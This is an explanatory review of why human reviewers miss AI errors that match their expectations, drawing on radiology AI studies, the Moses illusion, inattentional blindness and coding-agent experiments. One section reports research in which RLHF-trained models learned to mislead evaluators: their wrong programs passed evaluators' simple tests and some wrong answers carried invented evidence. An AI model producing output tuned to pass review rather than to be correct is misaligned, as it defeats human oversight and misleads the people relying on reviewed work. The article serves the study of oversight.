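# Why AI errors that match expectations escape human reviewers

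## What it means for an AI error to match expectations

In human review, a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist reads a machine-drafted report before signing it, and a programmer reads machine-written code before merging it. Much of the research starts from the suspicion that reviewers notice errors that look strange but miss errors that look like what they expected. This research draws on the psychology of attention, studies of how radiologists miss things, and newer experiments with AI systems.

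A missed pneumothorax on a chest X-ray is a clear example. A pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, partly or wholly collapsing the lung. It can kill within hours if untreated, but it may appear on the film only as a thin line at the lung's edge. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, gave one such film to four vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, and asked each whether it showed a pneumothorax. Two found it and described the line. The other two said no. One of these, HuatuoGPT-Vision, added that the lung fields were well expanded, that no air was visible outside the lungs, and that the mediastinum, the central compartment of the chest, had not shifted, which is what a radiologist might write about a healthy chest. Across 432 films with a pneumothorax,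 the two models that said no found none.

A clinician cannot detect such an error from the wording alone. Kale and Bajwa go further and conclude that a clinician has no way to catch it, which is too strong, since the clinician also has the film and their study tested no clinicians. Their models answered yes-or-no questions, whereas a hospital is more likely to use AI to draft whole reports. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes this workflow, in which the radiologist corrects the draft much as a senior doctor corrects a trainee's. Drafts can fail in the same way. In an example from *CXR-LLaVA*, a generated report correctly described fluid around the left lung but omitted the pneumothorax on the same side.

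Suppose instead that the draft had described a healing fracture of the kneecap. That is also false, and no radiologist would sign it.

An expectation-matching error is an AI error whose content is what the reviewer would have expected to see in that situation. An odd error conflicts with those expectations and so draws attention. The false "normal chest" is usually an expectation-matching error, and the kneecap is usually an odd one. Many errors fall somewhere between the two.

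Both definitions depend on the reviewer and the situation. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* shows the film of a 35-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest discomfort. He had fluid around the left lung and an enlarged heart, and one model reported a pneumothorax that was not there. That report would be startling on a routine screening film, but a pneumothorax is one of the things a doctor already looks for in a young man with chest discomfort.

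The definitions also leave out whether anyone misses the error. If "expectation-matching" meant "the kind people overlook", the claim that people overlook such errors would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. A researcher has to establish what reviewers expect separately from what they miss, for instance by asking them before they see the output.

### Typical, plausible, hard to verify, fluent

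Writers on AI errors often treat four properties as one. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) repeats a common definition of hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content", and readers can easily take "plausible" to cover all four.

Typicality is how often the same content is actually correct in similar situations. If most films from a screening clinic are normal, "normal" is the typical report.

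Whether an error seems plausible depends on what the reviewer knows. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, describes a biology video that put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 human experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one mentioned lacking the knowledge to judge it. The AI grader caught the error. A finding can also be plausible without being expected. For example, a radiologist would find an old rib fracture plausible on almost any adult's X-ray but wouldn't expect to see one.

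Difficulty of verification depends on how much effort a check takes and how reliable it is. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its main example is deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a future AI system. A missed pneumothorax, by contrast, matches expectations but can still be easy to verify, because a radiologist who looks for a large one will see it in seconds.

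An error can match a reader's expectations whether or not it is worded fluently. In a chest X-ray report, "lungs normal" matches what the reader expected even in broken English, and a description of the kneecap would be surprising even in perfect clinical prose. Fluency does seem to increase trust somewhat. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers tended to fill gaps and smooth over contradictions when a response was well written and well structured, and they often skimmed for familiar names instead of checking how the answer connected them. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* likewise notes, from earlier comparisons of AI and human radiology reports, that fluent text can mask clinically important errors.

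It can be hard to tell whether an error matches expectations. Google's Med-Gemini model, for example, reported an old infarct in the "basilar ganglia" of a patient's brain, a nonexistent structure whose name combines the basal ganglia and the basilar artery. The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that the paper introducing the model had more than 50 authors and that medical professionals reviewed it, yet the phrase still went into print. Google called it a misspelling. The phrase is absurd if taken literally, so it should count as an odd error, but a reader who expects "basal ganglia" may well read it that way. Nobody has established why the phrase got through, so the case is an illustration and only weak evidence.

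An error's strangeness helps a reviewer catch it only if the error contradicts something the reviewer expected, and reviewers have no expectation at all about some errors. Bowkis and colleagues call some of these "alien mistakes" because they do not resemble the mistakes people make. In their example, an AI agent builds a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may never think to check the file name.

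### Why AI systems produce such errors

Some AI errors match expectations because the model answers from what is usual in its training data instead of from the input. These are prior-driven errors. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays. The models most often invented common findings, such as cloudy areas in the lung (29.6%) and fluid around it (28.2%). They most often omitted rarer ones, including 71.2% of pneumothoraces and 75.0% of fractures. Wang and Li interpret this as a frequency bias learned in training.

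Radiologists' reporting habits may add to this. By convention, they report abnormalities and either leave out normal anatomy or cover it with a catch-all phrase. *ECHO* (2026) argues that such reports rarely state explicitly that a given region is healthy, and that models trained on them both invent and omit findings as a result.

Prior-driven errors are defined by the model and expectation-matching errors by the reader, but the two overlap. The model learned from reports by people with much the same training and caseload as the reviewer, so what is usual for the model is often what the reviewer expects. The overlap is imperfect, partly because models do not simply default to "normal". In Wang and Li's tests, Gemini 3 Flash made errors in 89.1% of its outputs on normal films, where any error has to be an invented finding.

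It is also hard to show that a particular error came from a prior. Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of their two failing models, and it could detect pneumothorax well above chance, most clearly on a second set of films that radiologists had marked by hand. So the models had registered some of the information in the image, but it did not reach their answers. That is compatible with a strong prior against pneumothorax, but Kale and Bajwa leave the cause open.

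Training on human approval also produces these errors, even if the model does not intend to deceive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model to get high predicted scores. This makes errors that people recognise rarer, because they score low. But wrong outputs that people take for correct score as well as correct ones, so training does not discourage them and may make them more common. As Bowkis and colleagues put it, the errors left over will resemble those that humans do not spot.

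Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave paid evaluators 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program. RLHF barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more of the outputs. On problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

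In the programming experiment, evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The obvious errors that evaluators looked for, such as reading past the end of a list, became less common. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain why they missed errors. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, those models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

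The models had 7 billion parameters and the judges were hurried, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. Training on approval favours any error that goes unnoticed, whichever of the four properties is responsible, and not just errors that match expectations. Some of the trained models' wrong answers got past the judges because they came with convincing invented evidence, and some wrong programs did because their code was harder to read.

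### Measuring a reviewer

The obvious measure is the catch rate, the share of erroneous outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong. In the first of Wen and colleagues' comparisons, it fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. The catch rate can mislead on its own, because a reviewer who flags everything has a catch rate of 100%. It should be reported with the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong.

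Signal detection theory uses these two rates to estimate a reviewer's sensitivity and criterion. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some evidence of an error, that erroneous outputs give more of it on average, and that the ranges for erroneous and correct outputs overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the ranges lie, or how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer requires before flagging an output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score checking tasks in a test of how well people work with AI.

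With H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, are:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

Dong and colleagues' study provides measured values for the model. They altered some of the AI grader's scores by two points or more on a five-point scale and showed them to 12 experts among its genuine scores, with a warning that the assistant could be wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores, and they caught larger alterations more easily. These rates give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, which indicate a moderate ability to tell correct scores from errors and a marked reluctance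 to flag scores. If the experts flagged scores more readily but were no better at telling them apart, they could catch 70% of the errors, but under the same model they would also flag about 27% of the correct scores.

### What review lets through

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 40 contain odd errors and 40 contain errors that match the reviewer's expectations. The reviewer catches 90% of the odd errors and 30% of the others, and corrects every error they catch. These rates are invented for illustration.

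| | Odd errors | Expectation-matching errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Caught | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Left after review | 4 | 28 | 32 |

Review cut the error rate from 8% to 3.2%. It also raised the share of errors that match expectations from half to 87.5% (28 of the 32 remaining errors).

Of the 48 errors the reviewer caught, 36 were odd, so most of the system's mistakes will seem easy to spot. Catching every odd error would remove only 4 more, while raising the catch rate for errors that match expectations from 30% to 50% would remove 8.

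Making reviewers more suspicious of every output is an inefficient way to catch errors that match expectations. If this reviewer also flags 10% of the 920 correct outputs, sensitivity is about 2.56 for odd errors and 0.76 for expectation-matching ones. To catch 90% of the expectation-matching errors by lowering the criterion alone, the reviewer would have to flag about 70% of the correct outputs, or some 644 of them, which is close to redoing the work from scratch.

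All of this depends on the difference between the two catch rates. If reviewers caught both kinds of error equally often, the errors that remained would still be split evenly between the two.

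## Whether plausible errors are caught less often than odd ones

The best evidence that people catch plausible errors less often than odd ones comes from psychology experiments on trivia questions, not involving AI. Experiments on AI mistakes mostly have similar results, but several measure how harshly people judge a mistake rather than whether they notice it, and in others the plausible errors were also harder to check.

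### The Moses illusion

When an experimenter asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two". They often do this even though they know that Noah took the animals in the Bible.

Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated the effect in 1981, warned participants that some questions might be flawed. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that participants still answered 52.3% of the flawed questions as if nothing were wrong, despite having the relevant knowledge. (The Conversation gives a figure of 80%, probably for the Moses question alone, since 52.3% is an average over four questions.) When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements to mark true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. They also tried other wrong names, and people missed the error more often when the name was closer in meaning to Noah. With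 Nixon, the illusion disappeared.

Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990), van Jaarsveld and colleagues (1997), Shafto and MacKay (2000) and Hannon and Daneman (2001) made the same comparison with other sentences, testing wrong words close in meaning to the right one against wrong words that were less close or unrelated. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of this work. One of Büttner's own test sentences names Batman or Thatcher, instead of Superman, as vulnerable to kryptonite.

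| Experiment | Measure | Close in meaning | Less close or unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Oostendorp and de Mul | Errors missed | 29% | 16% |
| Van Jaarsveld and colleagues | Errors missed | about 25% | about 10% |
| Shafto and MacKay | Errors detected | 67% | 91% |
| Hannon and Daneman | Errors detected | 53–56% | 64–68% |

The gap runs from 11 to 24 percentage points, always in the same direction.

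Laziness explains little of the Moses illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach let people win or lose money on their answers, and the illusion shrank only slightly. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, describe earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit that timed people's reading word by word. Readers spent at least as long on the wrong word when they missed it as when they caught it, so they weren't skipping it. Studying the true facts beforehand didn't help them catch more errors either. Reder and Kusbit concluded that people match a sentence to memory only roughly and accept it if the match is close enough. On this account, readers accept Moses in place of Noah because both are biblical figures.

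Kamas and colleagues also showed that catch rates in these experiments can mislead. They had students read the true facts in advance, with either the key name ("NOAH") or the answer ("TWO") in capitals. Capitalizing the name mostly made students readier to call any question flawed. They missed fewer of the flawed questions than when the answer was in capitals (24% against 33%), but they also got fewer of the sound questions right (90% against 94%), and their ability to tell the two kinds apart did not reliably differ. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, found a similar trade-off when they printed questions in a font that was hard to read. People caught more flawed questions but answered fewer sound ones correctly.

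This objection is weaker against the comparison between close and distant wrong words. If both kinds appear in one list among the same correct sentences, a reader who becomes more suspicious should catch more of both, so a general shift in criterion would not explain why readers catch one kind more often than the other.

Most participants in these experiments were ordinary readers or students, and professional reviewers may do better in their own field. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, set out to test whether experts still miss such errors in the subject they know best. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite their work as showing that expertise weakens the illusion.

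People who fall for the illusion may still have some sense that something is wrong. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had people answer questions under time pressure while holding something else in memory, then let them take their time to reconsider. Those who answered a flawed question as if it were sound were less confident than they were on sound questions, even in their first answer.

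### The same error in two settings

Replacing Noah with Moses and replacing him with Nixon are different errors, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of expectation. Moses and Noah have a lot in common, so readers may find them harder to tell apart whatever they expected.

Barton and Sanford (1993), whose results are also in Büttner's table, avoided this problem by putting the same error in different stories. They asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Everybody knows that survivors don't need burying, so people who missed the error didn't miss it for lack of knowledge. When the story was about a plane crash, between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem, depending on how the question was worded. When it was about a bicycle crash, between 73% and 93% did. A question about burial fits a plane crash, so readers more often overlook the word "survivors". When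 another version asked about the "surviving dead", which contradicts itself, only 23% noticed.

This is the closest the older literature comes to a clean test of expectation's effect, but burial is a strange topic to raise after a bicycle crash, so readers may have slowed down before they reached the word "survivors".

Baker and Wagner (1987) used a task closer to proofreading, in which participants underlined false information in short factual paragraphs. Participants found 80% of the false details in main clauses but 69% in subordinate clauses, where writers often put what the reader is supposed to take for granted. When "and" joined the two halves of the sentence, position made almost no difference (78% and 79%). Baker and Wagner varied the position of the error but not the predictability of the wrong word, so their result bears on expectation only indirectly.

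All of these errors contradict something the reader already knows. Someone reading about Moses has Noah's name in memory, but only the film contradicts the false "normal chest" report. A radiologist who doesn't look closely at the lung's edge has nothing to compare the report with. This suggests that errors like the false report could be harder to catch than Moses errors, but the trivia experiments can't show that they are.

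### Judging a mistake and noticing it

Several studies have varied the kind of mistake an AI system makes, and most of them asked people to evaluate the system. In an early example, *More Than Accuracy* (Heuer and Breiter, 2020) interviewed 15 students and engineers with a background in machine learning, who had just reviewed the output of three image-recognition systems. Some of them thought it less serious to mistake a cat for a dog than for an airplane, though they had a good chance of noticing either mistake because they had labelled every picture themselves.

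Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, ran a larger experiment, also with a simple system by current standards. Participants read 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions of a laptop or a jacket, each labeled with the product it supposedly described, and judged whether the label was right. Three groups saw labels with the same accuracy, 73%, but the eight wrong labels fell on different sentences. Participants estimated the accuracy at 66% when the errors were on easy sentences ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), 73% when they were on difficult ones, and 78% when they were on sentences that nobody could classify reliably ("I am going to buy a new cheap one").

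Papenmeier and colleagues also recorded how often people agreed with the labels, which allows a rough estimate of how many mistakes they caught. In each group, the ten sentences that held the mistakes had eight wrong labels and two right ones. Participants accepted 21% of these ten labels when the sentences were easy, 58% when they were difficult and 67% when they were impossible. If they accepted the two right labels as often as the other groups, who saw only right labels on those sentences, they caught about 99% of the mistakes on easy sentences, 50% on difficult ones and 36% on impossible ones.

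This very large spread comes from difficulty. "I am going to buy a new cheap one" fits a laptop and a jacket equally well, so the reader has no strong expectation for a wrong label to match. Some participants said they went along with the label when in doubt.

Müller (2025) compared AI errors labelled plausible and implausible in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*. Participants watched sequences of images of people near railway tracks, with a red highlight on each person the AI had supposedly detected, and rated its performance from 0 to 100. Here too, a plausible miss meant that the person was hard to see, because they were small, faint, partly hidden or in an unusual posture. An implausible miss meant that the person was in plain sight. In the first experiment, 33 people gave average ratings of 95.0 for perfect detection, 66.2 for plausible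 misses and 53.9 for implausible ones.

Ratings also can't show whether participants noticed an error. A participant might rate a plausible miss higher out of leniency, or because they too overlooked the person the AI missed. The ratings also reflected how dangerous the situation was, although Müller had told participants that the AI could not assess danger. Plausible misses averaged 36.3 when the missed person was on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 when the person was far away and off the tracks.

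In newer work with generative AI, even the difference in judgement largely disappears. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Whether the failures were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference ($0.23 against $0.25), although Anthis and colleagues had predicted that failures on easy ones would put people off more. Participants' general expectations of AI did drop slightly further after easy failures.

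The study by Anthis and colleagues is about trust after a known failure. Participants saw a summary of the tool's successes and failures before bidding, so they didn't have to detect any errors themselves. People can forgive an error they have noticed, as when a senior radiologist sees a faint line on a film and forgives a trainee for missing it.

### Silent defects in a coding agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured detection directly. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short programming tasks each, using a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits the program itself. Before participants could hand in a task, the code had to pass automatic tests, which they had been told covered only basic functionality.

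In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the tests. For example, a program meant to total gym members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In the other two, the defect was visible. The program might return an empty result, the tests failed, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Two of the 216 tasks had no usable outcome, which left 71 with silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of these defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high after a failure as after a success. If programmers also feel the faint doubt that Beucler and colleagues measured on trivia questions, it was of no practical help here.

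Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant's checking got. The 43 failures break down as follows.

| Where checking broke down | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required tests | 6 |
| Only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tests of a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
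| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

The catch rate was 32 of 71 (45%), counting people who recognised a defect but couldn't fix it.

Few participants skipped checking. More than half of the failures came from checks that were very unlikely to reveal the defect. Rerunning an example that the code already handles will give the expected answer again. To expose the refund defect, a participant had to suspect refunds first, then enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. The five misread results are closer to the Moses illusion, because the evidence was on the screen and the participant didn't see what it meant.

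Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience using AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came straight after a visible one, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed between the two groups, although the gap remained after adjusting for task difficulty. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40% against 39%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the short-term effect suggestive, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Participants improved more clearly from the first three tasks (28%) to the last three (51%), but by then they had both seen their results and had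 more practice.

The experiment doesn't compare plausible errors with odd ones, because failing tests alerted participants to the visible defects. A comment explained why the tests failed, and participants couldn't continue until they passed. If the same comment had accompanied the ignored refunds, most people would presumably have caught those too.

Differences among the silent defects may be better evidence about expectation. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts. In another task, the agent had to merge overlapping class times but keep classes separate when one began exactly as another ended. Its code merged those too, and only 1 participant in 12 fixed it. Most people expect a refund to reduce a bill, so a total that ignores one looks wrong once they see it. But programmers often merge time slots that touch when they solve the standard textbook version of this exercise,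 so participants may have expected to read the wrong code. The wrong code also differs from the right code by only an equals sign, so it may just be harder to spot. Dissanayake and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

### Separating typicality from difficulty

Nearly all of this work has the same confound, meaning that two possible causes vary together and the experiment can't separate their effects. In the studies by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Müller, the errors that people tolerated were by design the ones that are hard to recognise.

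An experiment to separate how expected an error is from how hard it is to check would have to measure both in advance, using people who don't take part in the main test. One group would read only the details of each case and write down what they expect the AI to report. Another group would read the report with the doubtful claim pointed out and judge whether that claim is true. Their speed and accuracy would show how hard the claim is to check once someone thinks of checking it. Papenmeier and colleagues did something similar for difficulty by having 54 people classify the sentences beforehand.

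The experimenter could then vary what reviewers expect while keeping the error the same, as Barton and Sanford did. Suppose radiologists see a film with a small pneumothorax and an AI report that says there is none. Half of them read that the patient came for routine screening, and half that the patient has sudden chest pain. The line on the film is equally faint for both groups, so if typicality matters in itself, the radiologists who read about screening should miss the error more often.

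Reviewers might also flag less overall when told a film came from screening, because screening films are usually normal. The experiment would therefore need correct reports with both kinds of referral. The false-alarm rate for each would show whether the referral changed reviewers' sensitivity to errors or only their threshold for flagging. Reviewers should have to mark the claim they think is wrong, since a low rating for the whole report could have many causes. Neither kind of error should trigger a warning.

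A study comparing plausible errors with odd ones would also need many different errors. Dissanayake and colleagues used six silent defects, and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. With only one or two errors of each kind, the result could depend on which errors the researchers chose. Beucler and colleagues' materials are a useful model because each of their 20 questions has a close and a distant wrong word for the same slot, such as Moses and Goliath.

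If reviewers caught plausible and odd errors equally often once both were equally hard to check, a hospital or software company should spend its money on making checks quicker and easier. If reviewers still missed more of the plausible errors, easier checks would not be enough, because reviewers would still have no reason to check a report that looks right.

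## Why expert image readers miss things in plain view

Even a radiologist who goes back to the film can miss what is on it. Psychologists have two overlapping terms for missing something in plain view.

Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something visible and unexpected while focusing on another task. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to watch a video of a ball game and count the passes made by players in white shirts. About half missed a person in a gorilla suit who walked into the middle of the game and thumped their chest.

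A looked-but-failed-to-see error occurs when someone looks straight at a visible item, expected or not, and misses it. The name comes from road-safety research, because drivers often insist after a collision that they looked where the motorcyclist was but didn't see them. In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) use the term more broadly, for any failure to respond to something clearly visible, including inattentional blindness. Overlooking a typo is another form, even though a proofreader is looking for typos.

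A radiologist who checks an AI report and misses a pneumothorax that the report left out is more like the proofreader, since every radiologist knows that a chest film may show one. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reserve "inattentional blindness" for objects that are entirely unexpected and that people can ignore while still completing their task. By this standard, people whose job is to find errors are rarely inattentionally blind to them, because they are already giving some attention to the possibility that something is wrong. They could still be inattentionally blind to errors that nobody thinks to look for, such as the revealing file name that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

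### A gorilla in the lung

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) gave 24 radiologists the familiar task of searching chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Each radiologist scrolled through five scans, which show the body in thin slices. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists (83%) missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it, according to Hults and colleagues. All 25 people without medical training who did the same task also missed it.

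Radiology researchers use eye tracking to sort misses into three kinds, using Kundel's scheme as described in *Errors in visual search* (2025). In a search error, the reader never looks at the target. In a recognition error, they look at it briefly, and in a decision error they look for a long time but still don't report it. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) cites estimates that between 24% and 36% of missed targets in mammograms are search errors. If so, telling reviewers to look everywhere would address at most about a third of the misses.

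### A tumour outside the search

Radiologists searching for one kind of abnormality can miss obvious signs of another disease. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists, half of them in training, to click on every nodule of at least 3 mm in a series of CT scans. The last scan came from a patient who also had a 9.1 cm breast tumour and swollen lymph nodes. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether that scan had shown signs of either. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) had missed the tumour and 15 (30%) had missed the lymph nodes.

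The true figure for the tumour may be slightly higher, because three of the 17 who reported signs of breast cancer may just have agreed with a leading question. These three had also said that the scan seemed no different from the others, or that they had noticed no other medical finding.

Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan online to 30 other radiologists, along with a checklist of findings that included lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia and a blocked lung artery. This time one radiologist (3%) missed the tumour and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes.

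A list can also make people more willing to tick things. Fourteen of the 30 ticked pneumonia, which Williams and colleagues do not mention among the scan's abnormalities. But nobody ticked a breast mass or swollen lymph nodes on a normal scan they also read, so a greater willingness to tick can't alone explain the improvement. The second group's lighter workload might explain some of it, because they read only two scans and didn't have to mark nodules.

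Experience did not protect radiologists from missing the tumour. Those who missed it had finished medical school an average of 12.1 years earlier, compared with 12.8 years for those who found it, and chest specialists did no better than others. The tumour's location may have mattered more. It was outside the chest wall, while the lymph nodes were inside, closer to where the radiologists were searching.

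It is debatable whether these misses were inattentional blindness in the strict sense. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (2019) points out that radiologists train to spot abnormalities outside the main purpose of an examination, and that hospitals usually expect them to report these. Radiologists would therefore find a breast tumour on a chest scan less unexpected than a gorilla.

Hults and colleagues describe a study by Garg and colleagues that found a similar pattern with MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. When the researchers told two radiologists to look for that type of lesion, the radiologists found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

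Instructions don't always make this much difference. In another experiment, Williams's group told radiologists that a set of abdominal scans came from either liver donors or kidney donors. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but found no more abnormalities there than in the other organ, and only 44% overall. Naming an organ may be too vague a hint, whereas the list in the breast cancer study named the disease.

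### An out-of-place sentence in a written report

Reviewers of AI reports read text as well as images. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors, none of them radiologists, four radiology reports and three minutes to read each. The doctors had to describe the abnormalities, grade their severity and propose a next step. In one report, the researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence into a passage about the bones.

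For 44 of the doctors, the sentence was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." For the other 46, it described how the pupils reacted to light in a normal eye examination. Thirty-three doctors (75%) marked or mentioned the television line, but only 10 (22%) marked or mentioned the eye examination.

Both sentences were out of place, but the eye examination was in language that doctors read every day, so the result resembles the Moses illusion. But the gap probably overstates how much more often doctors noticed the television line. Kates and colleagues asked about the patient's abnormalities, not about mistakes in the text. A doctor who noticed a normal eye examination had little reason to write it down. Doctors had more reason to comment on the television line, and one wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin and drew a smiley face.

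### How normal vision produces these misses

Wolfe and colleagues argue that even careful people miss visible things because of how vision normally works. Their model describes how a person searches an image.

The eyes fix on about four places a second. The functional visual field is the region around each place within which the person could recognise a target. It is smaller when the target is small and the image is cluttered.

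Even within this region, nobody can identify everything in one glance. Suppose someone is looking for a T among many Ls, and the region contains 17 letters. A glance lasts 0.2 to 0.25 seconds. At 40 to 50 letters a second, the highest rate researchers propose for this kind of search, that is enough time for 8 to 12 letters. At 20 letters a second, which Wolfe and colleagues consider more plausible, it is enough for only 4 or 5.

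What people are looking for influences which items they process. Nodules are small, white and round, so a radiologist searching for them picks out small white spots and passes over a large black gorilla. Wolfe and colleagues call this misguidance. It also affects viewers of the gorilla video, who are more likely to notice the gorilla if they are counting passes by the team in black.

After a person picks out an item, identifying it takes time. In the model, evidence builds up for each thing the item could be until one possibility reaches its threshold. Unlikely things have higher thresholds, which prevents people from constantly seeing things that aren't there. If no possibility reaches its threshold soon enough, the person moves on to another item. A separate limit ends the whole search, and it comes sooner when targets are rare.

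A limit on the time spent on each item would explain how people can attend to a target and still miss it. In one set of experiments, people searched for specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and for any member of a category, such as fruit. Recognising a lemon as a fruit takes longer than recognising a shoe one has already seen. When the specific objects were much more common, people missed the category targets seven times as often. Wolfe and colleagues see no reason to think that people attended to the category targets less often, and infer that people learned to move on before recognising them.

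People don't feel they are missing anything. They get a rough impression of the whole scene without identifying each item, and according to Wolfe and colleagues, they experience the most likely scene that fits this impression. After a quarter of a second, they are likely to believe they saw everything that was there.

If the model is right, a radiologist could glance at the edge of a lung, miss a faint pneumothorax and think the chest is normal. An AI report of a normal chest would then agree with what the radiologist believes they saw. This is an extrapolation, because Wolfe and colleagues did not study AI reports. The model also has several adjustable thresholds, so it is easy to fit to almost any miss after the fact.

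In the model, such misses are partly due to chance, so a second reader, or the same reader on another day, might see something missed the first time. *Errors in visual search* (2024) found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost completely random. People missed faint targets more consistently. Reading a film twice should therefore help more with an obvious pneumothorax than with a faint one.

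### Different failures under one name

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) object in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* that "failing to see" covers at least six different things. The table applies their list to a radiologist who fails to report a small pneumothorax.

| Failure | What happens to the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Memory | Sees the line but has forgotten it by the time they check the report |
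| Confidence | Sees the line but isn't sure enough to mention it |
| Noticing | Sees the line without registering that it is there |
| Degraded vision | Sees only a vague smudge |
| No awareness | Processes the line unconsciously |
| Total failure | Doesn't process the line at all, for instance because their eyes were moving |

The first three happen after seeing, and the other three are failures of seeing itself. Some of these distinctions are controversial because philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people can consciously see something without noticing it and whether unconscious perception exists.

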